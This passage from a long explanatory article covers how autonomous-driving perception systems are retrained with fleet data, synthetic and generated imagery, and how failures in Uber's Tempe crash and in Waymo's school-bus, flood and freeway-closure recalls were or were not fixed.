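The team then kept only frames with several pedestrians or cyclists, discarding 99.34% of the stream, and labelled 100 of the remaining frames by hand. These 100 frames roughly doubled the number of labelled people. After retraining, the small detector's mAP at an overlap of 0.5 was 17.45% higher in relative terms, but its recall was 2.45% lower.

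| Version of the retrained network chosen for its | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mAP | +17.45% | +4.17% | −2.45% |
| Best balance of mAP and F1 score | +14.50% | −6.08% | +12.79% |
| Best recall | −9.90% | −39.16% | +26.05% |

All three rows come from the same training run, saved at different points, and all changes are relative to the network without the new data. (The F1 score combines precision and recall.) Bogdoll and colleagues recommend the middle row because they want to miss few pedestrians without too many false alarms. They used the same validation images to choose these versions and to score them, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. They also ran only one round. They did not compare their 100 frames with 100 random ones, so the gain may come as much from having more labels as from how they chose the frames.

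### What retraining does to everything else

A network uses the same weights in every condition. Training it to recognise wheelchair users better also changes its outputs for lorries, cyclists and empty roads. Developers therefore check the new network on everything the old one could do, which is called a regression test.

Comparing the old and new networks object by object helps. Suppose a slice of night-time cyclists includes 12 that only the old network found and five that only the new one found. If the networks were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A developer with 200 slices would see around 14 such false alarms in every release, and would probably miss a real decline in a slice with ten cyclists.

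The standard protection is replay, which mixes old data into each new round of training. Luo and colleagues mix their new scenes with ordinary driving data in a fixed proportion and add some scenes from earlier rounds. They also reject any version whose error on ordinary driving is more than 10% above that of the original network. These are the results for ReCogDrive:

| Round | Avoids the pedestrian | Forward progress with no pedestrian | Error on ordinary driving |
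|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 39.0% | 0.884 | – |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.791 | +2.3% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 0.676 | +4.2% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 0.669 | +5.4% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 0.680 | +1.3% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 0.733 | +3.1% |

Error on ordinary driving stayed within the limit, and for the other vision-language model, AutoVLA, it fell by 13%. Every round included replay, so the table shows how much the network retained but not how much of that retention was due to replay. Progress past the same vehicle when nobody was behind it also fell. Some of that drop is intended, because in the example drives the car slows down before reaching the vehicle.

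The score on the repaired failure can be misleading by itself. Every new pedestrian scene had a twin with the same vehicle but no pedestrian. In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues left the twins out of training, and the rate of avoiding the pedestrian rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But the model had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there, and its progress on an empty road fell from 0.669 to 0.224. In the case of the man in the wheelchair, the equivalent would be a detector that draws a box around every dark shape at dusk.

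When the same models were then trained to stop at stop signs, ReCogDrive's score on pedestrians fell from 76.5% to 66.9% after two rounds and recovered to 73.3% after four. Starting from the pedestrian version, it also learned to stop less reliably than a fresh copy of the original network, stopping correctly 35.8% of the time compared with 66.7%. AutoVLA lost only one point on pedestrians, but it too learned to stop less reliably than a fresh copy.

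A regression test can miss a serious decline if it is open-loop, meaning that the model's predictions do not move the car. Retraining more than doubled AutoVLA's rate of avoiding the pedestrian in an open-loop test, but when the model drove the simulated car, its collision rate rose from 36% to 75%. Two more rounds of training, this time with the model driving, reduced the collision rate to 12%.

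### Why one round is seldom enough

On a single type of failure, ReCogDrive gained 28 points in its first round and fewer than 10 in the next four combined. A detector on the road fails in many ways, and repairing a common type of failure leaves the rarer ones. Suppose there are 1,000 types, and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common happens a tenth as often as the most common. Repairing the most common type would remove 13% of all failures, repairing the top ten would remove 39%, and repairing the top hundred would remove 69%. Examples of the hundredth most common type would also take a hundred times as much driving to collect as examples of the most common.

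Repairs also create new failures. A detector that has just learned to recognise wheelchair users may begin to confuse them with people pushing shopping trolleys, and nobody could have collected examples of that error before the repair. Because failure rates change, there is reason to measure them again after each round.

Developers normally add each repaired failure to a permanent test set, so that they notice if it returns. After some years this set may hold thousands of cases, and the network will pass nearly all of them because developers kept retraining it until it did. The pass rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the network fails on the road. The rule of three doesn't apply either, because the cases are not a random sample of encounters. To estimate the failure rate on the road, developers need a separate sample of recent driving, chosen without regard to past failures.

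A benchmark can lose its independence in the same way even if no test image enters the training data. In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) improve a detector with generated videos. In each round, they select the 75 lowest-scoring of the 150 validation scenes and generate training videos to suit them. They edit only training scenes, which avoids direct copying, but they report their main result, a 4.1-point gain in mean AP over a baseline that replays the dataset, on the same 150 validation scenes. Part of the gain may come from fitting the training data to the weaknesses that these scenes reveal. Testing on new streets would give a fairer figure.

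Luo and colleagues avoid this by using 20 scenes to steer the cycle and another 20, which don't influence any decision, for the final score. *WeVisOne-VL* likewise keeps formal benchmarks out of its feedback loop. It also keeps near-duplicate images together, in either the training or the test data, through every update. This matters more as searches for similar images add frames. Once developers have examined the failures in a held-out test and collected data to fix them, they need a new one.

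A cautious developer first runs the new network in the car without letting it steer, compares its output with that of the current one, and looks at the frames where they differ. Release then starts the next round, in which the same signals that revealed the man in the wheelchair (braking, disagreement and uncertainty) continue to reveal failures. However, *Physical AI* describes a robot system called Sirius-Fleet, in which a model predicts when a robot is about to fail and requests human takeover. These requests become rarer as the robot improves, so each round has fewer failures to learn from.

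### Tesla and Waymo

The largest data engines belong to companies with vehicle fleets. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026 Tesla's data engine had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, with a target of 10 billion for safe unsupervised driving. Waymo uses what it calls an "outer learning loop", in which a model known as the Critic reviews more than 100 million miles of driverless operation and flags poor driving. The driving system then practises on the flagged cases in a simulator.

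Tesla and Waymo look for failures differently. According to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), Tesla's cars send in data when a specified event occurs, and Tesla then labels the data automatically and retrains quickly. The survey describes Waymo as testing first in simulation. In its assessment, Tesla's approach exposes the system to more real conditions but is hard to reproduce, while Waymo's is easier to reproduce and interpret but expensive to scale up.

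The mileage figures are a poor measure of the training data. If data is collected only when certain events occur, most of the 9 billion miles probably produced no labelled recordings. Triggers also detect only the kinds of events that somebody anticipated, and a Critic that evaluates driving may not flag a pedestrian the network missed if the error had no consequences.

Outsiders can't measure how often that happens. Bogdoll and colleagues list the engines of Tesla, Nvidia and the robotaxi company Cruise as covering every stage of the cycle, but all three are proprietary, and the sources for the list are two recorded talks and a company blog post. To judge such an engine, an outsider would need to know what share of all misses the triggers catch, how accurate the automatic labels are, and on which slices performance got worse after each release.

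## Can synthetic data fill the gaps?

A data engine can only collect examples of conditions its cars have filmed. If no car has filmed a wheelchair user in snow, developers can make training examples by altering recorded images, rendering scenes in a simulator, or generating images with a model trained on real footage. All three methods usually produce labels with little human work, but both the images and the labels can be wrong.

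### Adding fog to clear images

Augmentation means altering recorded images. Developers have long flipped and recoloured their training images, and newer methods also use information about the scene. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2024) uses a map of each pixel's distance to add fog around objects, and a map of surfaces to add reflections of objects in a wet street.

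The usual formula for fog mixes a pixel's original colour J with the colour of the fog A:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, 37% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera. If the distance map wrongly puts the car at 25 metres, the formula gives 61% and the car looks too clear.

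The original labels still apply because nothing in the scene has moved, but any errors in them remain. A correct label can also become unreasonable. In this fog, less than 2% of the light from a pedestrian 200 metres away gets through, so keeping her bounding box trains the network to report someone who isn't visible in the image.

For *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool added fog to Cityscapes photographs to make 20,550 foggy images. Training on these images significantly improved results on 101 real foggy images, while removing haze from the images helped only slightly. A follow-up, *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019), used 25,000 fully rendered images with exact distance data. Training on these worked better on real fog than training on photographs with fog added using imperfect distance data,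 and combining the two worked best.

### Rendering streets

A simulator computes an image from three-dimensional models, so it can label every pixel exactly. An early example is SYNTHIA, a virtual city that Ros and colleagues released in 2016. It has more than 213,400 images in varied seasons, weather and light, labelled in 13 categories, according to *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023). *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Image Segmentation in Real-Time* (2020) reports that training on these images together with real street scenes significantly improved segmentation. *Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision* (2017) found that combining real and rendered content within the same image also helped networks generalise.

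Exact pixel labels can still produce wrong bounding boxes. In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) coloured each pixel by category and used a script to draw a box around every connected patch of one colour. Two overlapping tricycles would form a single patch and get one box, while a pole in front of a car could split the car into two patches. The script repairs small breaks, but this does not separate merged objects.

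### Generating video from a recorded layout

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, describe NVIDIA's system for generating driving videos:

1. Software turns the map and boxes from a labelled recording into a video of plain lines and blocks.
2. A language model rewrites the description of the scene, changing only the weather or time of day.
3. A video model generates a realistic scene that follows the layout and the new description.
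4. A second model can extend the front view to the other cameras.
5. A vision-language model rejects clips with visible faults, about 3% of the total.

The lines and blocks that guide the video also serve as its labels. If the video model leaves out a pedestrian or draws her in the wrong place, her label is wrong. The final check covers faults such as disappearing objects, but its instructions do not call for comparing the video with the blocks.

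In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in their own video generator. They used a vision-language model to check whether each box contained the right kind of object. The check passed for 90.6% of boxes in generated video and 95.4% in real video, which suggests that about five more boxes per hundred were wrong in the generated video. They checked only objects more than 100 pixels across, so the result provides little evidence about distant pedestrians.

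### What did NVIDIA's generated clips add?

Ren and colleagues trained detectors on real clips alone, then added generated versions of the same clips. The lane scores below are F1 scores. The vehicle scores are a version of average precision that tolerates errors in distance but penalizes them. All range from 0 to 100.

| Task and real training data | Test clips | Real only | One generated clip per two real | One generated clip per real |
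|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes, 2,000 clips | All | 53.2 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Lanes, 2,000 clips | Fog | 52.4 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| Vehicles, 2,000 clips | All | 19.0 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Vehicles, 2,000 clips | Fog | 16.7 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Vehicles, 20,000 clips | All | 30.7 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Vehicles, 20,000 clips | Fog | 27.2 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Vehicles, 2,000 clips, six cameras | All | 22.1 | 22.8 | 21.9 |
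| Vehicles, Waymo's public data | All | 44.6 | 45.9 | 43.9 |

Generated clips improved the score in every row at the lower ratio. At the higher ratio, the scores in the last two rows were slightly below the real-only score, though differences this small could be due to chance variation between training runs.

A much simpler method, a standard software library that imitates rain, fog and darkness with image filters, raised the lane score to 54.8 at the lower ratio, half the improvement from generated video. More real data helped far more than either. Increasing the number of real clips from 2,000 to 20,000 raised the vehicle score in fog from 16.7 to 27.2, whereas adding generated versions of the 2,000 clips raised it only to 19.5.

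In another test, Ren and colleagues added 420,000 generated clips to 1,000 human-labelled real ones, and average precision rose by 55%, from about 26 to 41. They estimate that matching this would take 9.3 times as many real clips. But the generated clips came from the layouts of 52,000 other real recordings, which already had automatic labels. A developer who has those recordings could train on them directly, so a fairer test would compare the generated clips with them.

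### Why the benefit can shrink or reverse

Networks trained on rendered images do relatively poorly on real ones. Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2018) write in *Effective Use of Synthetic Data for Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation* that rendered objects have natural shapes but unrealistic textures. A network that learns to recognise lorries partly by their unnaturally smooth paint will not find that clue in real images. Motion blur, colours and the usual positions of objects can differ too.

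Generated video looks more realistic, but a gap with real data remains. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested generated images as a substitute for real images of a target region. The DETR3D detector scored a mean AP of 48.8 when trained on real images from the region, 45.5 on generated images alone, and 40.0 on real images from elsewhere. A second detector, PETR, did slightly worse on generated images alone (49.1) than on real images from elsewhere (50.6). Training on both generated images and real images from elsewhere gave the best scores, 51.0 for DETR3D and 55.8 for PETR, slightly above those from local real images.

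A simple example explains why synthetic data helps most when real data is scarce. Suppose a network has to learn the average length of a type of lorry. Real lengths vary with a standard deviation σ of 1 metre, and the simulator's lorries vary as much but are b = 10 cm too long on average. With n real and m synthetic examples, the typical error of the combined average is:

error = √( σ² / (n + m) + (b · m / (n + m))² )

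Adding synthetic data reduces random error by increasing the total number of examples, but it also introduces the simulator's bias, which grows with the synthetic share.

| Real examples | No synthetic | Half as many synthetic | Equal numbers | Three times as many synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.0 cm | 16.7 cm | 15.0 cm | 12.5 cm |
| 100 | 10.0 cm | 8.8 cm | 8.7 cm | 9.0 cm |
| 400 | 5.0 cm | 5.3 cm | 6.1 cm | 7.9 cm |

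With 25 real examples, the random error is so large that adding biased synthetic examples still improves the estimate, but with 400, adding the same ones makes it worse. Unlike an average, a neural network can learn to treat real and synthetic images differently. Developers can also train on synthetic data first and finish on real data, so that the real images correct some of the bias.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar reversal with rendered images. They trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images from a rural Chinese county, adding 0, 2,100 or 4,200 synthetic ones. On 517 real test images, the mean AP of their best detector, YOLO11m, rose from 73.3 with no synthetic images to 75.8 with 2,100, then fell to 70.7 with 4,200. They recommend adding 2,100, but only five of the 13 detectors improved with that mixture, and the average across all 13 fell from 70.0 to 69.5. With 4,200 synthetic images,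 12 of the 13 did worse than with real images alone, and the average was 66.9.

The experiment probably underestimates the value of synthetic data for new places. All the real images came from about 145 minutes of video recorded in one county, so the real training images may closely resemble the test images. Zhu and colleagues also trained the real-only detectors on a different computer, possibly with different batch sizes. Their results don't establish the best ratio of synthetic to real images for other projects, and they cite another study in which accuracy peaked with four synthetic images for every real one.

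### Tests on real rare objects

The proportion of synthetic data among examples of a rare condition matters more than the proportion in the whole dataset. Adding 500 generated clips of the condition to 50,000 real clips makes the dataset about 1% synthetic, but if the real clips contain almost no examples of the condition, nearly everything the network learns about it comes from synthetic data.

Moustafa and colleagues (2025) propose generating data only for such gaps. Developers would first test a detector on synthetic images of combinations of conditions from the operational design domain, including larger combinations where safety depends on them. They would then generate training images for the weak spots, retrain the detector and test it again. The paper reports no experiment. If the same generator produces both the test and training images, the detector could improve on the tests by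 learning the generator's peculiarities, so the final check needs real images.

Cheng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on real examples of a rare object, a lorry carrying large trees whose branches hide almost all of the vehicle from behind. They had found fewer than five clips of such lorries in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of the labelled tree lorries in the test set. After they added 500 generated clips to the training data, it found 69.7%, and its mean AP on ordinary objects hardly changed (66.7 to 66.8).

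This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but the test set has only 99 labelled boxes. At ten frames a second, one lorry in view for ten seconds could supply that many. Cheng and colleagues also did not compare adding the generated clips with training the detector more often on the few real ones.

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *One Image is All You Need*, tested six rare classes from two public datasets. They added 280 generated images to 5,318 real images of roadworks, and 60 to 2,605 real images of lakes, rivers and coastal waters. The detector Grounding DINO labelled the generated images, so any rare object it missed has no box. These are the AP scores for the YOLO11s detector:

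| Class | Real training images | Generated images | Test images | Real only | With generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 69 | 100 | 44 | 10.6 | 19.9 |
| Police vehicle | 87 | 100 | 45 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| Bike lane | 61 | 40 | 26 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| Other roadwork objects | 48 | 40 | 14 | 0.1 | 13.1 |
| Animal on water | 72 | 40 | 4 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| Float | 20 | 20 | 3 | 0.0 | 38.4 |

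The average score rose from 15.6 to 27.6, but more than half of the increase came from floats, which appear in only three test images. The score for police vehicles fell, possibly because the generated ones lacked the fine details that distinguish them from ordinary cars. The score for swimmers also fell, from 35.9 to 20.7, although the team had added no images aimed at that class. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop for swimmers to confusion between small objects on the water.

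Researchers in other fields report similar benefits. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) reports that synthetic images from generators adapted with 20 to 50 real images improved detection of rare classes in medical images and industrial inspection.

### Can a generator make what its training data lack?

The main objection to generated data is that the recorded footage used to train a generator may lack the same rare conditions as the detector's training data. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that generators often perform poorly on events that are underrepresented in their training data. Cheng and colleagues found that training on general driving footage did not guarantee reliable control over rare objects. To generate tree lorries, they had to train the model further on a set of clips that was half ordinary footage and half footage of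 tree lorries.

A generator may be able to combine things it has seen separately, such as a street recorded in sunshine and fog recorded elsewhere. NVIDIA's improved results in fog support this. However, NVIDIA trained the generator on driving footage chosen to include a mix of weather, so the results show that it can transfer familiar weather to other streets. They are not evidence that it can produce weather it has never seen. Combining familiar elements can also create unlikely scenes. One rewritten description in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* has snow falling on a street lined with palm trees.

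Implausible scenes are a greater problem when developers steer a generator towards dangerous scenes. According to the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), this can produce physically impossible events, and better results on synthetic data may not reduce risk on real roads.

The other reply is that generators can draw on much broader data than driving recordings. NVIDIA's system, for example, starts from a video model trained on tens of millions of clips. Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing three ways of making new images from the same reference pictures. A generator that learned only from the reference picture lowered the average for the six rare classes from 15.6 to 12.3. A general-purpose image generator with loosely rewritten prompts also lowered it, to 13.8. The same generator raised it to 27.6 when language models first described the scene's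 layout, the object's size and the camera position in detail. This suggests that broad training can help if the instructions are precise enough, although the small test sets make the size of the effect uncertain.

Developers must know what is missing to give a generator precise instructions, so generated data are most useful for gaps they have already identified. Developers also need real examples to check the result. Hammam and colleagues point out that augmentation lets developers save scarce real images for validation and testing, but that is harder when developers need those images to train the generator. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether their 99 test boxes came from clips kept out of the generator's training. They had fewer than five clips in total, so each one used to train the generator left one fewer for an independent test.

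## Do failures found in service stay fixed?

Developers can test a repair on held-out scenes, but they learn whether it lasts only when the cars return to the road. In the United States, part of the evidence from the road is public, because investigators publish reports on serious crashes and manufacturers must file a report when they recall vehicles. These reports cover the whole driving system, including the software that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. In several cases, the car detected the danger but the prediction or planning software responded incorrectly.

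### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. This is how the software interpreted the woman, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

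| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
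| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving sideways. It instead predicted her path from how objects of the new class usually behave. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary.

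The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The crash also happened within the operational design domain (ODD) that Uber had set, which allowed night driving at up to 45 mph on mapped roads.

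By the time the software predicted a collision, the woman was about 22 metres away and the car could not stop within Uber's limits on braking. The software then waited another second before braking, a delay Uber had added to avoid hard stops for false alarms. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, she was about 50 metres away. Under the same limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, ignoring any lag in the brakes. A correct prediction of her path at that moment might have saved her, even if the software still classified her as a bicycle.

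The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber changed the software's rules so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In a simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. Perception had evidently improved as well, but the NTSB's account of the technical changes does not mention new training data. Uber had also changed how the software combined data from its sensors, which could explain the improvement.

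The simulation reproduced a single crash that the engineers already knew about, so it was weak evidence of how the system would handle other jaywalkers. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its cars were still on that loop when the NTSB reported a year later, and had had little chance to repeat the failure in the conditions that produced it.

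### School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars have had far more opportunity, since the company carries passengers in more than ten American cities. Its best-documented recurring failure involves school buses. Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after media reports of a Waymo driving around a bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*).

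In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, and its filing gives a different cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then set off again too soon. The software has a feature that keeps a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which had caused no such trouble until a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In some cases the software then calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Regression tests are meant to catch this kind of decline before release.

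Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Six weeks later it began installing an update that prioritized waiting for the bus, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It said it believed the fixes were sufficient and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

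Austin's school district, which has cameras on all its buses, recorded more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing its total for the school year to 24 (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

The January case had a cause that the update could not have addressed. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for a bus on the opposite side of the road and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The assistant made the final error, but the car presumably sent the question because its software was uncertain about what it had detected.

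Waymo collected new data in early December, when the district lent it a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo confirmed the exercise to FOX 7, calling it a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", and said it was reviewing what it had learned. It did not say whether it trained a network on the recordings.

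Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said that two or three more violations followed. The cars involved may still have been running software from before the exercise, so these violations don't show that the data were useless. But four hours in a car park can't have supplied much variety. In the January case, the bus stood on a five-lane road, and other traffic was passing it while the Waymo waited.

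On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the software update, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing.

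Without the total number of incidents, we can't conclude that the update failed just because most of them came after it. Suppose there were ten incidents in the two months before the update, and the update cut the rate by two-thirds. There would still be about 13 more over the next eight months of school, which is a majority, and growth in the fleet would add to them. The update clearly didn't eliminate the failure, but it may have made it much less common.

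Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road in San Antonio that had a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping.

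The car had detected the water, so the failure lay at least partly in the decision to continue. More training images of floods would not fix a rule that allows a car to enter water it has detected. They might help if the software drove on because it could not estimate the depth, but the filing does not describe how the software reached its decision.

Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the ODD. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. A company can do this within hours and without new training data, but someone has to predict where the water will be.

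In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway* reported that one car was stranded in floodwater in Atlanta for nearly an hour. The same failure, or a very similar one, had therefore returned within weeks. It is unclear which, because the recall concerns only faster roads and neither outlet gives the speed limits. Waymo had not supplied a final remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall that month.

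Narrowing the ODD also reduces the supply of new examples. Cars that avoid floods do not record them, so a company that later wants to lift the restriction has to collect flood data another way, for example with human-driven cars.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has restricted freeway driving three times in 2026 because its cars drove into roadworks. The first two restrictions appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it calls operational mitigations, including better awareness of planned closures.

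On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again.

The June recall addressed both explanations. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed remote staff to help more. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

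On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars conducting a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind it. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only where the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it would not necessarily help on an open road.

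California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too, but continued testing on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

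Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to another Reuters report, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, published in The Straits Times. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned junctions where police direct traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this problem on 6 November, too recently to know whether the fix will last.

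The incidents also came in clusters. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area and all three near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are liable to make the same mistake at the same set of cones. The rule of three applies only to independent encounters, so a thousand cars safely passing one closure would be much weaker evidence of a repair than cars safely passing a thousand different closures.

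### How do these failures fit with Waymo's safety record?

Waymo answers its critics by citing its overall record. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, Waymo is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on the company's own data from 170 million driverless miles. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited a similar figure to The Robot Report and said high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

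The record and the repeated failures can both be real, because a fleet-wide average gives little weight to rare conditions, as the average loss does in training. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once every 10,000 miles and wrongly enters one in a hundred. In 170 million miles, the fleet would meet 17,000 closures and enter 170 of them. If one entry in 200 injured somebody, the record would contain about one such injury. The failure rate at closures could double without visibly changing the average. A statistic about pedestrians is even less informative about these failures, since few people other than construction and emergency workers walk on freeways.

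The number of failures also grows with the fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, while accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles. A construction crew's risk depends on how many cars enter its lane, regardless of the average elsewhere. California's ban reflects this distinction by applying only to freeways, and Waymo still carries passengers on surface streets.

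Human drivers fail in these conditions too. Austin's school police have issued more than 7,000 citations for passing buses, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles. Travis Pickford, the school police's assistant chief, says that about 98% of cited drivers did not get a second citation that semester, whereas Waymo got 24. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its fleet drives far more than any one person, and a fair one would count violations per stopped bus encountered. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives no rate for humans or Waymo.

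### Was new training data part of any fix?

The Austin exercise is the only confirmed collection of new data in these cases, and Waymo has not said publicly what it did with the recordings. The three Waymo recall filings don't mention training data. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's form empty each time, although it explained some of the causes elsewhere on the form.

The construction-zone remedy is the most likely to have involved retraining, since it was supposed to improve recognition. Engineers could have done that by adding images of closures, correcting labels, lowering a detection threshold or giving the car better information about planned roadworks. If they added images, the filing does not state how many, or whether they came from the failed drives. The November failures could then have happened because the new images were too similar to one another, or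 because the cars recognised the closures but the planning software again prioritised something else.

An outsider would need two things to distinguish these explanations: the perception network's output from the three cars near Burlingame, and its miss rates before and after the June update on closures kept out of training. The NTSB obtained perception output for Tempe, which is why the public can follow that failure almost moment by moment. For Waymo's failures at closed lanes, neither the output nor the miss rates are public.

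## Which failures remain when the data are ample and clean?

Some failures of automated cars have little to do with training data. The planning software can respond wrongly to something the perception network detected, as may have happened when a Waymo car drove into floodwater. The network can also fail in ways that more data of the same kind would not fix.

### Fifty networks from one dataset

Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so training twice on the same data produces two different networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes these random choices. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier first trained on about 300 million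 other images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

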